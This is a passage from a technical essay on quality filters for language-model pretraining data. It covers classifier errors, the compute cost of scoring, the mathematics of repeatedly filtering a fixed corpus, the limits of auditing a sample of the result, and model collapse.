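Some of the increase may be legitimate, because the FineWeb-Edu grading instructions mention coherence and a clear writing style. A disorganized page should score somewhat higher when it becomes easier to follow. But the instructions also require relevance to school subjects, and the rewrite did not make the tea review more relevant to them. The rewrite also changed some details. The customer had only "left off the 'heaping'" from a heaping teaspoon, but the new version specifies a level one. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that such noise makes their exact figures approximate, but changes this small are unlikely to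 explain a gain of more than two points.

A higher score after restyling would be harder to defend in a filter meant to find expertise, because faithful restyling doesn't change who wrote a page or whether its claims are true. If the score rises anyway, the filter's working definition of expertise includes something besides authorship and correctness.

### Errors by the annotator and errors by the copy

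A distilled scorer can be wrong because the large model that graded its training examples, the annotator, was wrong, or because it failed to copy the annotator accurately. For any document, the two errors add up:

distilled score − intended score = (annotator's score − intended score) + (distilled score − annotator's score)

The distinction matters because more training examples or a larger distilled scorer can reduce copying errors, but not the annotator's.

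Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked the annotations made by the large model Llama 3.1 70B for errors by having master's students grade 100 documents under the FineWeb-Edu instructions, with three students per document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers conclude that much of the classifiers' problems comes from the annotation.

That figure describes an unusual sample, so it does not estimate how much Llama overrates web pages in general. The researchers first picked the documents whose classifier scores had changed most with restyling, so the sample favors pages whose scores depend heavily on style. They then balanced the sample so that high and low Llama scores were equally common, although most web pages score low. When good pages are rare, high scores are more likely than low ones to be overestimates, so this balancing could produce part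 of the gap even if Llama's errors averaged zero across the web. The grading also does not show whether Llama, like the small classifiers, scores a page higher when only its style changes.

Large models agreed with people more closely on a set of documents chosen differently. For *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025), 15 trained annotators graded 511 documents spread across the FineWeb-Edu scale, again with three people per document. The scores from Llama 3.3 70B and a Mistral model matched the human grades well. Google's Gemma 3 tended to score documents about a point too high but was among the best at ranking them.

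Ali and colleagues also found that training small scorers to imitate large models did little harm. On translations of the documents into 35 languages, the small scorers matched the human ranking slightly better on average than the large models did, partly because they used continuous scores instead of whole numbers.

These results are compatible with the restyling experiment. Careful presentation and educational content often appear together on ordinary web pages, so a scorer that relies on presentation can still rank most pages correctly. Changing one without the other exposes the error.

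Because Gemma gives high scores, a cut-off such as 3 out of 5 would admit more documents with Gemma than with Llama, even though the two rank documents in much the same order. A cut-off chosen for one scorer therefore cannot safely be reused with another. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a fixed percentage of documents instead.

### What better benchmark results support

One can reply to these audits that the filters work. Training on FineWeb-Edu improved results on academic tests, which strongly supports one of the four readings of expertise, usefulness. A developer who wants a better model may not care whether the classifier gives higher scores to pages with headings. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) openly adopts this reading, defining quality as usefulness for pretraining as predicted by a classifier, "not intrinsic document quality".

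How useful training text is depends on the model, as the experiment with scrambled text showed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing English web text into twenty tiers by quality score and testing how many to keep. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. Usefulness also depends on the test. Nait Saada and colleagues found that no trusted set was best on every test.

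Some filters may also favor text that resembles benchmark questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes hiding 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents. The DCLM classifier ranked every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make any such questions that had leaked onto the web about 20 times as common in the training data. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the questions high, but the *Gaperon* team's classifier, trained on grades for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, did not noticeably favor them.

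Leaked questions probably do not account for all of the gains. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-Baseline, compared a model's scores on whole tests with its scores on the same tests without the questions that overlapped heavily with the training data, and found little difference. But a model could also benefit from seeing many short questions with direct answers, even if none of them appear in the test. The DCLM classifier learned from assistant-style answers and Reddit explanations, which have that form.

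*DataComp-LM* found that filters that agreed more with people did not reliably produce better models, which suggests that benchmark gains don't reflect what people recognize as good text. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors judged whether 499 random documents would be useful for training. The filter that agreed with them most, which prompts a language model to judge each document, had about an 82% chance of ranking a document they approved above one they rejected. A model trained on its selection scored about 28.5% on a collection of tests, while several simpler classifiers produced models that scored above 31%. The simpler classifiers that produced the best and worst models agreed with the human judges about equally, at 73% on the same measure.

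Reflection AI found a closer relationship between agreement with people and usefulness for training. On a small set of documents that its staff had chosen to expose mistakes, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, the DCLM classifier had a 65% chance of ranking a good document above a bad one. The figure was 52% for FineWeb-Edu, barely better than guessing, and 91% for Reflection AI's own classifier. Models trained on the DCLM classifier's selection also needed 1.35 times as much computation to predict general web text as well as models trained on Reflection AI's selection. The two studies tested different things, since the *DataComp-LM* judges had to guess what would help a model, while Reflection AI used documents whose quality it considered unambiguous. Together they suggest that a classifier can both agree with people and select useful training data, but that doing one doesn't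 guarantee the other.

Successful filters also differ in what they select. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated highly in one snapshot of the web. Only 368 websites were in the top 1,000 for both. If both selections improve test results, that does not show that either classifier uses the one correct standard.

When filtering improves a model's test scores, developers may not know which feature of the selected text is responsible. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, used a classifier trained only on Nordic languages to select French text. A model trained on that text averaged 41.5% on French tests, compared with 40.9% for text chosen by a classifier trained on French and 39.5% for unfiltered text. Changing the random sample used to train a classifier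 could change French scores by 0.8 points, more than the 0.6-point gap between the two classifiers, so the Nordic classifier did about as well as the French one without having seen any French examples. Turki and colleagues say that it may have learned something general about good writing, or only formatting common to many languages, such as Wikipedia markup and the templates of instruction data.

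Benchmark gains provide little information about the other three readings of expertise. They do not show who wrote the selected pages, and they are poor evidence of difficulty, since FineWeb-Edu raised scores while marking down text too advanced for schoolchildren. They reflect correctness only indirectly, because a model trained on a false claim about kidney disease loses no marks unless a test covers that claim. Reversing the Wikipedia experiment, by keeping a page's style and changing its facts, would check correctness more directly. A scorer that measures correctness should then lower its rating, while one that relies on presentation would barely change it.

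## The cost of scoring a corpus

A scorer would probably have to be a large model to spot a false claim in a well-presented page, and running a large model over a whole pool can take far more compute than training the successor. Developers therefore use small scorers, which need less compute but are worse at judging expertise. They can estimate the compute in advance with two standard approximations.

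### Operations for reading and training

Let *N* now be the number of parameters in a model and *D* the number of tokens in the pool. When a model reads text, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or about 2*N* operations per token. Training also requires computing how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as many operations as reading, so training takes about 6*N* operations per token in total.

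Suppose developers score the whole pool, keep a share *k* of it, and train a successor once on what they kept:

scoring cost = 2 × *N*_scorer × *D*

training cost = 6 × *N*_trained × *k* × *D*

scoring cost / training cost = *N*_scorer / (3 × *k* × *N*_trained)

The size of the pool cancels out. If developers keep a tenth of the pool (*k* = 0.1), the ratio works out as follows:

| Scorer | Successor | Scoring cost ÷ training cost |
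|---|---|---|
| Same size as the successor | Any size | 3.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 29 |
| Distilled scorer, 110 million parameters | 8 billion parameters | 0.05 |

In the first case, training on a token takes three times as much compute as scoring it, but the scorer processes ten tokens for every one that the successor trains on. Scoring and training would take equal compute only if developers kept a third of the pool.

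Actual compute differs somewhat from these estimates. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) counts operations for Llama 2 models in more detail and gets totals 12% to 20% above 6*N* per token. This correction applies to both reading and training, so it barely affects the ratio. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that its pretraining took about 8.3*N* operations per token, mainly because the software repeated some calculations to save memory. At that rate, the same-size ratio would fall from 3.3 to 2.4. Training on the selected text four times instead of once would lower the ratio from 3.3 to 0.8.

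### The cost of each further round

If the scorer is the same size as the model being trained and re-scores the whole pool, each further round takes 2*ND* operations for scoring and 0.6*ND* for training, or 2.6*ND* in total. For a model with 8 billion parameters (*N*) and a pool of 10 trillion tokens (*D*), that is about 1.6 × 10^23 operations for scoring and 4.8 × 10^22 for training.

Developers could instead use the same 2.6*ND* of compute to train on an existing selection for 4.3 passes, close to the point where repeating data starts to bring diminishing returns. Another round of filtering is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than those passes would. In the CLIP experiments, longer training did better than repeated filtering.

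Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, give a test for whether selection costs less than training once on the full pool. If the selected text contains a share *α* of the tokens, and scoring costs a share *ρ* of the full training run, selection is cheaper when

*ρ* < 1 − *α*

Here *α* is 0.1 and *ρ* is one third, so one round takes 43% of the computation of a full run, two rounds take 87%, and three take 130%. But the basic loop begins by training a model on the whole pool, which is already a full run, so it can save computation only if the developers already have a scorer or train the first one on a sample. Passing the test also doesn't show that the selected text is good because, as Luo and colleagues note, a random subset passes too.

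Nested filtering is much cheaper, because the pool shrinks. After a first round costing 2.6*ND*, the second costs 0.26*ND* and the third 0.026*ND*.

Developers could also store old scores and recompute only some of them. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, scores were based on how training on each example would change the model. After 40 more training steps, the stored scores still ranked examples almost as fresh ones did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95, but the top tenth by stored score missed 10% to 22% of the examples that a full recomputation would have kept. Recomputing about 30% of the scores recovered the full selection. Forty steps is a small change compared with training a new model, so scores from a previous round could be much further out of date. Reusing scores also keeps the old standard of expertise, which prevents drift but gives up any improvement in the scorer's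 judgment.

### Written answers and partial reading

The formula applies to a scorer that reads each document and outputs a single number. If the scorer also writes a rationale, each token it writes requires about as many operations as a token it reads but takes much longer. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

*Essential-Web v1.0* measured this effect while labeling 23.6 billion web documents by subject, difficulty, correctness and other properties. The documents averaged about 1,000 tokens, and the original format required about 791 tokens of output for each. Replacing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 500-million-parameter one, while keeping that format, made labeling only 3.6 times as fast. Cutting the output to 51 tokens then increased the speed by a further factor of ten.

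When a model gives short answers, it spends most of its time reading the documents. *propella-1* (2026) reports this for its own family of document-labeling models, which produce compact output.

A common compromise is to let only the large model write at length. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 scored a sample of pages criterion by criterion, and the distilled scorer learned to predict only the final score. In tests for *Essential-Web v1.0*, shortening the small scorer's output did little or no harm to its performance. This may not hold when expertise means correctness, because a model may need to write out the steps of a proof before it can tell whether the proof works.

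Reading less of each document reduces computation proportionally. Halving the number of tokens read would lower the same-size ratio from 3.3 to 1.7. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German corpus whose developers cut documents to 4,096 tokens before a 70-billion-parameter model graded them. Such a limit leaves a typical web page intact and mostly affects books, theses and long papers, where much expert writing appears. A scorer that read only the first 4,096 tokens of Wiles's manuscript could not find a gap later in the proof.

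### Cheaper scorers

Distillation reduces the amount of text the large model has to score. In *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, Kong, Gunter and Pang (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read the middle 1,500 tokens of each of two million web documents and answer yes or no to whether the excerpt was "educational and engaging" for a college student. They trained small classifiers on the answers, used them to score a pool of 878 billion tokens, and kept about a quarter.

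A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the selection scored 35.5% on MMLU, compared with 30.0% for one trained on the full pool. It matched the full-pool model using at most 70% of the training computation. That figure comes from training curves, so it excludes the computation used for selection. By the formulas above, labeling took about 4 × 10^20 operations and scoring with the largest classifier took 1.8 × 10^21. Together these are about 5% of the operations needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, so most of the saving remains. Scoring the entire pool with the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken nearly three times as much computation as training.

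The size of the distilled classifier mattered less than the size of the labeler. Models averaged 50.7 on nine tasks when an 85-million-parameter classifier chose their training text and 51.4 when a 1-billion-parameter classifier did, compared with 48.6 without selection. When a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, about 98% of them were "yes", and the resulting selection was no better than the full pool.

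A distilled scorer judges most documents without the large model's knowledge and reasoning, and it adds copying errors to the labeler's own. But distillation need not make every judgment worse. On random pages, the small *Essential-Web v1.0* model agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than its teacher did about educational level (0.79 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but more about technical correctness (0.72 against 0.52). Agreement with other models doesn't establish that the small model can recognize correct claims.

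Another way to save computation is to select data with a small model and train a larger one on it. *CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores documents with a pair of 150-million-parameter models. The first is trained on general web text, and the second is a copy fine-tuned on a sample of the desired text. A document scores well if the second model predicts it better than the first does.

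If one unit is the cost of a small model reading one token, the total cost is

3*m* + 2*τn* + 3*nL*

The first term is the computation for training the small model on *m* tokens, the second is for both models to read *τ* candidate tokens for each of the *n* tokens selected, and the third is for training the larger model, which takes *L* times as much computation per token as training a small one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues needed about 1.5 billion selected tokens to match a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion random tokens at predicting books. With *m* = 3.1 billion, *τ* = 16 and *L* = 5.5, the total is 82 billion units, compared with 412.5 billion for the random data. Computation fell by a factor of five and training data by a factor of about 17, a difference due to selection, which accounted for 70% of the new total.

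If developers supplied a sample of expert writing, the scorer might reward its genre and formatting, as trusted-set filters do.

FastText, the word-and-phrase classifier used in the *DeepSeekMath* search, takes the least compute of the common scorers. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 GPU-hours with a classifier based on a language model, and under 1,000 hours with fastText on a single server with 80 CPUs. A model trained on the report's fastText selection averaged 45.9 on nine English tests, compared with 44.6 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

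They also retrained the classifier in rounds, using pages that the current version had accepted and rejected. To check whether a selection still helped, they added it to the last stage of training a 1-billion-parameter model and tested the model, which gave some evidence of usefulness that didn't depend on the classifier's own scores. The check took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a test model from scratch.

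FastText can recognize specialist vocabulary, but it can barely judge an argument. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" differ by one word, and the surrounding phrases don't show which is true. Even identifying a topic can be difficult. In a comparison for *Essential-Web v1.0*, a simple baseline fastText classifier found only 25% of the pages on websites known to be about programming, while filtering by labels from a 32-billion-parameter model found over 96% and kept a similar share of the pool. The baseline did not have the repeated retraining that *DeepSeekMath* used.

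Developers can save compute by combining small and large scorers in a cascade. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a model trained largely for Russian, filtered mathematical text with a 500-million-parameter model first, then ran an 8-billion-parameter classifier on the pages that passed. If the first filter passed a tenth of the pool, this would take about 16% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. However, the larger classifier cannot recover useful pages that the first filter rejects. An earlier filter with 180 million parameters was usually right about the pages it accepted, but the developers dropped it because it discarded too many useful ones.

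### Published bills

Several projects have published the cost of scoring their pools. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports it for FineWeb-Edu, and *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) reports it for a Chinese corpus filtered by a similar method.

| Project | Scorer | Text scored | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | Small text-embedding model | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 (Nvidia H100) |
| *CCI3.0-HQ* | About 500 million parameters | About 1.5 billion documents | 9,700 (Nvidia A100) |
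| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 500 million parameters | 23.6 billion documents, 24 trillion tokens | About 90,000 (AMD MI300X) |

The chips differ in speed and the scorers differ in how much they write, so the compute figures are only roughly comparable. Larger scorers would need far more compute. The *Essential-Web v1.0* scorer ran 50 times as fast as its 32-billion-parameter teacher, which implies that the teacher would have needed about 4.5 million GPU-hours to label the same documents. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) estimated that labeling all of FineWeb-Edu with a commercial model, Gemini Flash, would cost about $46 million. They instead used a cascade that started with simple word statistics and fastText.

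Each cost covers one pass over the pool. A loop that re-scored the full pool with distilled scorers would incur a similar cost every round, and the newest model would also have to label a fresh sample. Reusing the old distilled scorer would avoid the labeling, but then the newest model would have no influence on the selection.

### When costly selection beats more training

Yin and Rush tested whether compute-intensive data selection is worthwhile by counting selection and training against the same compute budget. They fine-tuned over 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on selections from about 100 million tokens of instructions and answers. The methods that used the least compute chose examples that shared words with the target task or had similar embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Selecting by perplexity used more, because it requires running a language model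 on every example. The method that used the most, called LESS, estimated how training on each example would affect performance on the target task. Scoring the entire pool with LESS takes about as much compute as training a model the size of the scoring model on all of it.

When Yin and Rush counted only the compute used for training, LESS performed best. When they also counted selection, the methods that needed the least compute did best for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The more compute-intensive methods became worthwhile at 70 billion, where a 7-billion-parameter model selected the data. From curves fitted to the results, they estimated that the trained model must be about 5 times the scorer's size for perplexity-based selection to be worthwhile, and about 10 times for LESS. Reusing the scores also helped. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, LESS matched the most efficient methods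 when its selection compute was spread over 10 target tasks, and beat them at 20.

Asking a model for a one-number rating takes about as much compute as measuring perplexity. In the basic loop, however, the successor is no larger than its scorer. If each successor had to be five times larger than its scorer and then become the next scorer, developers who began with 8 billion parameters would need models of 40 billion, 200 billion and then a trillion. These ratios come from fine-tuning for particular tests, so they may not hold for pretraining on expert text, where a rating might be more or less informative than perplexity.

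Selection has reduced total computation in some pretraining experiments. Luo and colleagues cite MATES, which updates its selection as training proceeds. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it matched training on random data with 43.3% of the computation, including the computation used for selection. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results from 1 billion selected tokens than from 10 billion unselected ones, but cautions that this does not by itself establish a saving in computation. In its run with 4 billion tokens, selection took 76.5 of the 184 GPU-hours.

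The best share of the pool to keep may also depend on the training budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked documents by their similarity to benchmarks and found that larger budgets favored looser filters. For a budget of 10^23 operations, it predicted that keeping the top 10% of one pool and the top 30% of another would work best. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in their experiments after accounting for random variation, and suggested that extrapolation in the other study might explain the disagreement. If the best share does rise from 10% to 30%, the compute needed to score the pool with a model the same size as the one being trained falls from 3.3 times the training compute to 1.1 times, mainly because training on the larger selection takes three times as much compute.

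## Mathematical results on filtering a fixed corpus repeatedly

Robin Young's *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, which formalizes nested filtering for harmful text, argues mathematically that extra rounds of scoring improve the selection. Young starts from evidence that filtering harmful documents out of pretraining data makes a model safer without making it less capable, and proposes using the resulting model to filter the data again. The same mathematics applies to expertise if "harmful" is replaced with "inexpert".

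Young's paper presents only theory, and Young calls on researchers with the means to pretrain models to run experiments. The nearest published test, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, used captioned images instead of text documents.

### Why nested filtering must stop

Call the pool *C*_0 and the corpus that remains after *k* rounds *C*_*k*. In each round, developers train a model *M*_*k* on *C*_*k* and keep only what it approves:

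*C*_(*k*+1) = the documents in *C*_*k* that *M*_*k* approves

For expertise, approval could mean a score of at least 3 out of 5. Each round can remove documents but never add them, so a finite corpus must eventually stop changing. Young calls the final corpus self-consistent, meaning that the model trained on it approves every document in it.

The proof gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. Each round could remove only one document, in which case a pool the size of the one labeled for *Essential-Web v1.0* would need billions of rounds. A round that removes nothing doesn't prove that the process has finished, because training is partly random and another model trained on the same corpus might reject something. If developers keep a fixed share of the documents each round instead of using a threshold, the process stops only when almost nothing is left.

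Full re-scoring has no such guarantee, because rejected documents can return. If a model trained on terse proofs preferred worked explanations, and a model trained on worked explanations preferred terse proofs, the selection would alternate forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats a similar example from earlier work on models that influence their own later training data. The model there is a single number between 0 and 1. When it is above one half, all the new data are 0s, and otherwise they are all 1s. Retraining sets the model equal to the data, so it alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

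Retraining does settle down under certain conditions. Let *ε* measure how far the data move when the model changes, *β* how strongly a change in the data affects the next training step, and *γ* how sharply the training error curves upward around its minimum. If the error is smooth and has this bowl shape everywhere, retraining converges to a single stable model when

*ε* × *β* / *γ* < 1

The data must therefore respond only weakly to the model. Language models don't meet these conditions, because their training error isn't convex (bowl-shaped). A cut-off score of 3 also makes the data respond abruptly, since a tiny change in the scorer can raise a document's score from 2.99 to 3.00 and admit it. These jumps may average out over billions of documents.

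Farina and Perdomo prove that a weaker kind of stability is possible no matter how the data change in response to the model. It requires a training method whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among all the models the method has produced is then nearly stable. In a filtering loop, developers would have to draw each scorer at random from all the earlier rounds. The selection would then be stable on average, but individual scorers could still differ in what they rate as expert.

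### Self-consistent but wrong

A corpus can be self-consistent without being correct. A collection of astrology manuals is self-consistent if a model trained on it rates astrological writing as expert. If the scorer approves everything, the unfiltered pool is self-consistent before the first round. An empty corpus is also self-consistent, because it contains nothing to reject. One pool can contain many self-consistent corpora, and Young's theorem does not establish which of them the loop will reach.

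The stable result can even be the worst one available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved with a simple construction. In a version with one parameter, let the model be a number *θ* between −1 and 1, let the data it brings about be *z* = 0.8*θ*, and let its error be

½*θ*² − *θz*

For any given data, the error is lowest when *θ* equals *z*, so each retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.8. A model that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches the stable point at 0. But the data change with the model, and substituting 0.8*θ* for *z* gives an error of −0.3*θ*². This error rises from −0.30 at the start to −0.19 after one retraining and is 0 at the stable point, the highest value possible. Each retraining therefore minimizes the error on the latest data but increases the error once the data change in response. Miller and colleagues compare stable models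 to an echo chamber, where people find their ideas reassuring because they hear them repeated.

When a repeated filter finds nothing more to remove, that is stronger evidence of a good result if there is independent reason to trust most of the data. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) trains a model, measures how strongly each data point pulls it in the direction where the pulls vary most, removes some of the points that pull hardest, and retrains until there is nothing more to remove. The paper proves that if only a small share of the data is corrupt and the good data do not vary too widely, the final model is likely to be near a solution that clean data would also support.

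Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, studied a form of full re-scoring. Their procedure keeps the examples on which the current model has the lowest error, retrains on them and scores the whole pool again. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing. Digits made up 78% of the selection after one round and 97% after five. They set the procedure to keep slightly less than the true share of digits, so it started with a good estimate of how much of the pool was clean.

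They also analyzed pools that mix several sources, each with its own pattern. For linear regression, they proved that the procedure converges towards a source if the starting model is already close enough to it and the source makes up a larger fraction of the pool than the fraction kept. If a pool were half clinical research and half health marketing, a procedure of this kind that kept 40% could converge towards either one, depending on the starting model.

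Both methods rely on good data being common. Expert text is a small part of the web, so a procedure that treats the majority of the data as good could discard expert text as outliers.

### The decay law

Young also estimates how quickly harmful text disappears. If each round catches a share *p* of the harmful documents that remain, the share left after *n* rounds is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.5, half remains after one round, a quarter after two and about 0.1% after ten. Young presents this as following from the weak assumption that the filter's quality stays constant.

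The arithmetic is right, but it relies on the strong assumption that each round catches a new share of the inexpert documents that every earlier round missed. If a fixed scorer and threshold remove half the inexpert documents in the first round, they remove none in the second, because every remaining document has already passed. *p* then falls to zero, even though the scorer's quality is constant in the ordinary sense.

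Any further progress has to come from differences between one model and the next. If the catch rate is *p*_1 in the first round, *p*_2 in the second and so on, the share left is

(1 − *p*_1) × (1 − *p*_2) × … × (1 − *p*_*n*)

If the rate starts at 50% and halves each round, this product never falls below about 29%. Young also notes that successive models may read the same written standard differently, so the rate could change for reasons unrelated to skill.

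Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing the formula. They had 20 language models rank résumés for the same job and select the top quarter. If the models had chosen independently, all of them would have rejected (1 − 0.25)^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants. They actually rejected around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of this agreement is error. But on one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

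Models of different designs also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that gives only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Each model judged whether pieces of writing met written criteria, and human verdicts served as the reference. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Noisy human labels or unstated conventions among the raters may explain part of the overlap. Still, the models in these studies came from different developers. Successive models in a filtering loop would share a design and much of their training text, so their errors would probably overlap at least as much.

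An experiment by Diakonikolas and colleagues also supports Young's view that retraining can expose errors that an earlier round missed. They planted misleading examples in a spam filter's training emails. With 3% of the data corrupted, two rounds of removal kept the error at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, but it was much higher for the other six. Some planted examples had looked normal because the model, distorted by the rest, classified them correctly. They stood out once the others were gone, and a third round brought the error in all six cases down to at most 7.4%. An inexpert page could be hidden in the same way if training on similar pages had led the scorer to accept it. Experiments are needed to determine whether this effect outweighs shared blind spots in language models.

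A loop can have a better guarantee if people check each round. Yrjänäinen, Jonasson and Magnusson (2025), in *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees*, analyze a process for correcting errors in a dataset. A program proposes a batch of edits, a person checks a random sample, and the developers accept the batch only if enough of the sample is correct. If a batch contains *λ* edits for every existing error, and a share *r* of the edits are wrong, the expected number of errors is multiplied by

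1 − 2*λ*(½ − *r*)

With *λ* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, each accepted batch cuts the errors by 16%. At *r* = 0.5 the number of errors stays the same on average, and above that it grows. Simulations followed this pattern. Errors shrank exponentially when a sample of the edits was checked. Without the check, errors stayed level on average when half of the proposed edits were wrong and grew exponentially when five eighths were. The process is used on the Swedish parliamentary record, a corpus of over 500 million words, with a sample of 50 edits for each proposal.

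In a filtering loop, experts could similarly read a sample of the documents that the newest model marks for removal, and developers could cancel the round if too many rejections were mistaken. This check would be an anchor, but it would not be enough for the decay law to apply, because the proof by Yrjänäinen and colleagues also assumes that the program keeps finding a steady proportion of the remaining errors. Human checks do not help the next model find errors that earlier models missed.

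### How much useful text survives

Young gives a bound on how much capability the filtering costs. It multiplies the share of useful documents that are also harmful by the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, and treats the product as the most that the model can lose. A small example shows that this fails. Take 100 harmful documents and 100 useful ones, with 20 documents belonging to both groups. If the filter removes just those 20, it has removed 20% of the harmful documents, and 20% of the useful documents were harmful. The bound then gives a retention of at least

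1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

But 20 of the 100 useful documents are gone, so the true figure is 0.80.

The result holds on average under an extra assumption. If a harmful document's chance of removal does not depend on whether it is useful, and the filter removes no harmless documents, then a filter that removes 20% of the harmful documents will remove, on average, four of the 20 that are also useful. Average retention is then 0.96, though individual cases can differ.

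This assumption is doubtful for expertise, because scorers do not remove documents at random. For example, the strictest expertise filter that Wettig and colleagues tried evidently discarded much of the text that teaches everyday physical tasks. The number of documents is also a crude measure of capability. Removing the only clear explanation of a subject could weaken a model a great deal, even though removing 20 copies of a page has very little effect.

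### Reweighting instead of deleting

In a softer variant of Young's proposal, the model compares documents in pairs, and those it ranks higher get more weight in the next round of training. This variant doesn't have to remove any documents, so a later model can restore weight to one that an earlier model rated too low.

A mild preference applied repeatedly can add up to a strict filter. If a favored kind of text starts as 1% of the training mixture, and every round doubles its weight relative to everything else, it makes up 56% of the mixture after seven rounds and 91% after ten. The preference accumulates this way only if each round multiplies the previous weights, and not if developers calculate new weights from the original pool each time. Even then, which texts the model favors may still change.

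The proof that nested filtering must stop does not cover this variant, because weights can keep shrinking without reaching zero. Comparisons also provide no minimum standard, so in a pool of bad documents, the least bad would win most of its comparisons and gain weight.

### Auditing the final corpus

Young argues that repeated filtering offers a new way to supervise AI systems, because people can read the filtered corpus even though they cannot easily interpret a model's internals. This is an advantage, but a corpus of useful size is far too large to read in full, so reviewers would have to sample it.

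Suppose reviewers read 3,000 documents chosen at random and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad documents is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.001. The reviewers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the documents are bad. In a corpus of a billion documents, about a million could still be bad. To lower that limit to a thousand, the reviewers would need to read about three million random documents and find nothing wrong. At one minute per document, this would take 50,000 hours.

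The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every bad document they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Reviewers are likely to miss bad documents when they are judging correctness in a specialist field, where finding one error can take an expert days.

Reviewers who read only the final corpus cannot see what repeated filtering removed. If it had removed every forum answer written by a physician, each remaining page could still look excellent. Reviewers could also sample the discarded documents, but even if a sample of 3,000 from nine billion contained no mistaken rejections, there could still have been nine million overall. Those could be most of the expert text in some small field.

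Some faults are visible only in the corpus as a whole. A reviewer might reasonably accept every page kept by the biased filter in Pope's scenario. To find this kind of bias, reviewers would have to compare the proportions of different kinds of text before and after filtering. Reading the documents on which successive models disagree, as Young suggests, would also help reviewers see where the standard has changed, but they would miss any error that all the models share.

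## Mathematical results on training on selected model output

In the generate-and-select design, the model writes the candidates itself, so each round changes both what the scorer can choose from and what the next model will write. Researchers have analyzed this loop mathematically in some detail, but they nearly always assume that the standard of selection stays fixed. Most of their results therefore describe how a loop magnifies a proxy gap that existed at the start, and only one of the theories below describes drift.

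### Loss of rare content

Even without selection, models trained only on the output of earlier models gradually lose information. This is called model collapse, and it affects rare content first. If a word has frequency *p* and the model writes *M* tokens, the chance that the word never appears, as Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, explains, is

(1 − *p*)^*M*

Suppose a drug's name makes up one token in a million and the model writes a million tokens. The name will be missing from that text 37% of the time. When it is missing, a simple successor that only counts words in the text will never write the name, and neither will any later model. Riis proves that a word's expected frequency stays the same from one round to the next, so the process has no bias against rare words. But a word's actual frequency fluctuates, and once it reaches zero it stays there. Geneticists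 call the similar loss of rare gene variants in small populations "drift", but this kind of drift involves no change in a scorer's standard.

Adding new human text can reverse the loss. If a tenth of each million tokens is new human writing, the drug's name has about a 10% chance of returning in each round.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured the loss with a model that predicts each word from the two before it. The first model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each successor learned from the same amount of text, made up of its predecessor's output and, in some runs, fresh passages from the book. Le counted how many words outside the book's 1,000 most common remained in the training text, relative to the first generation.

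| Fresh human text in each generation | Rare words left after 12 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |
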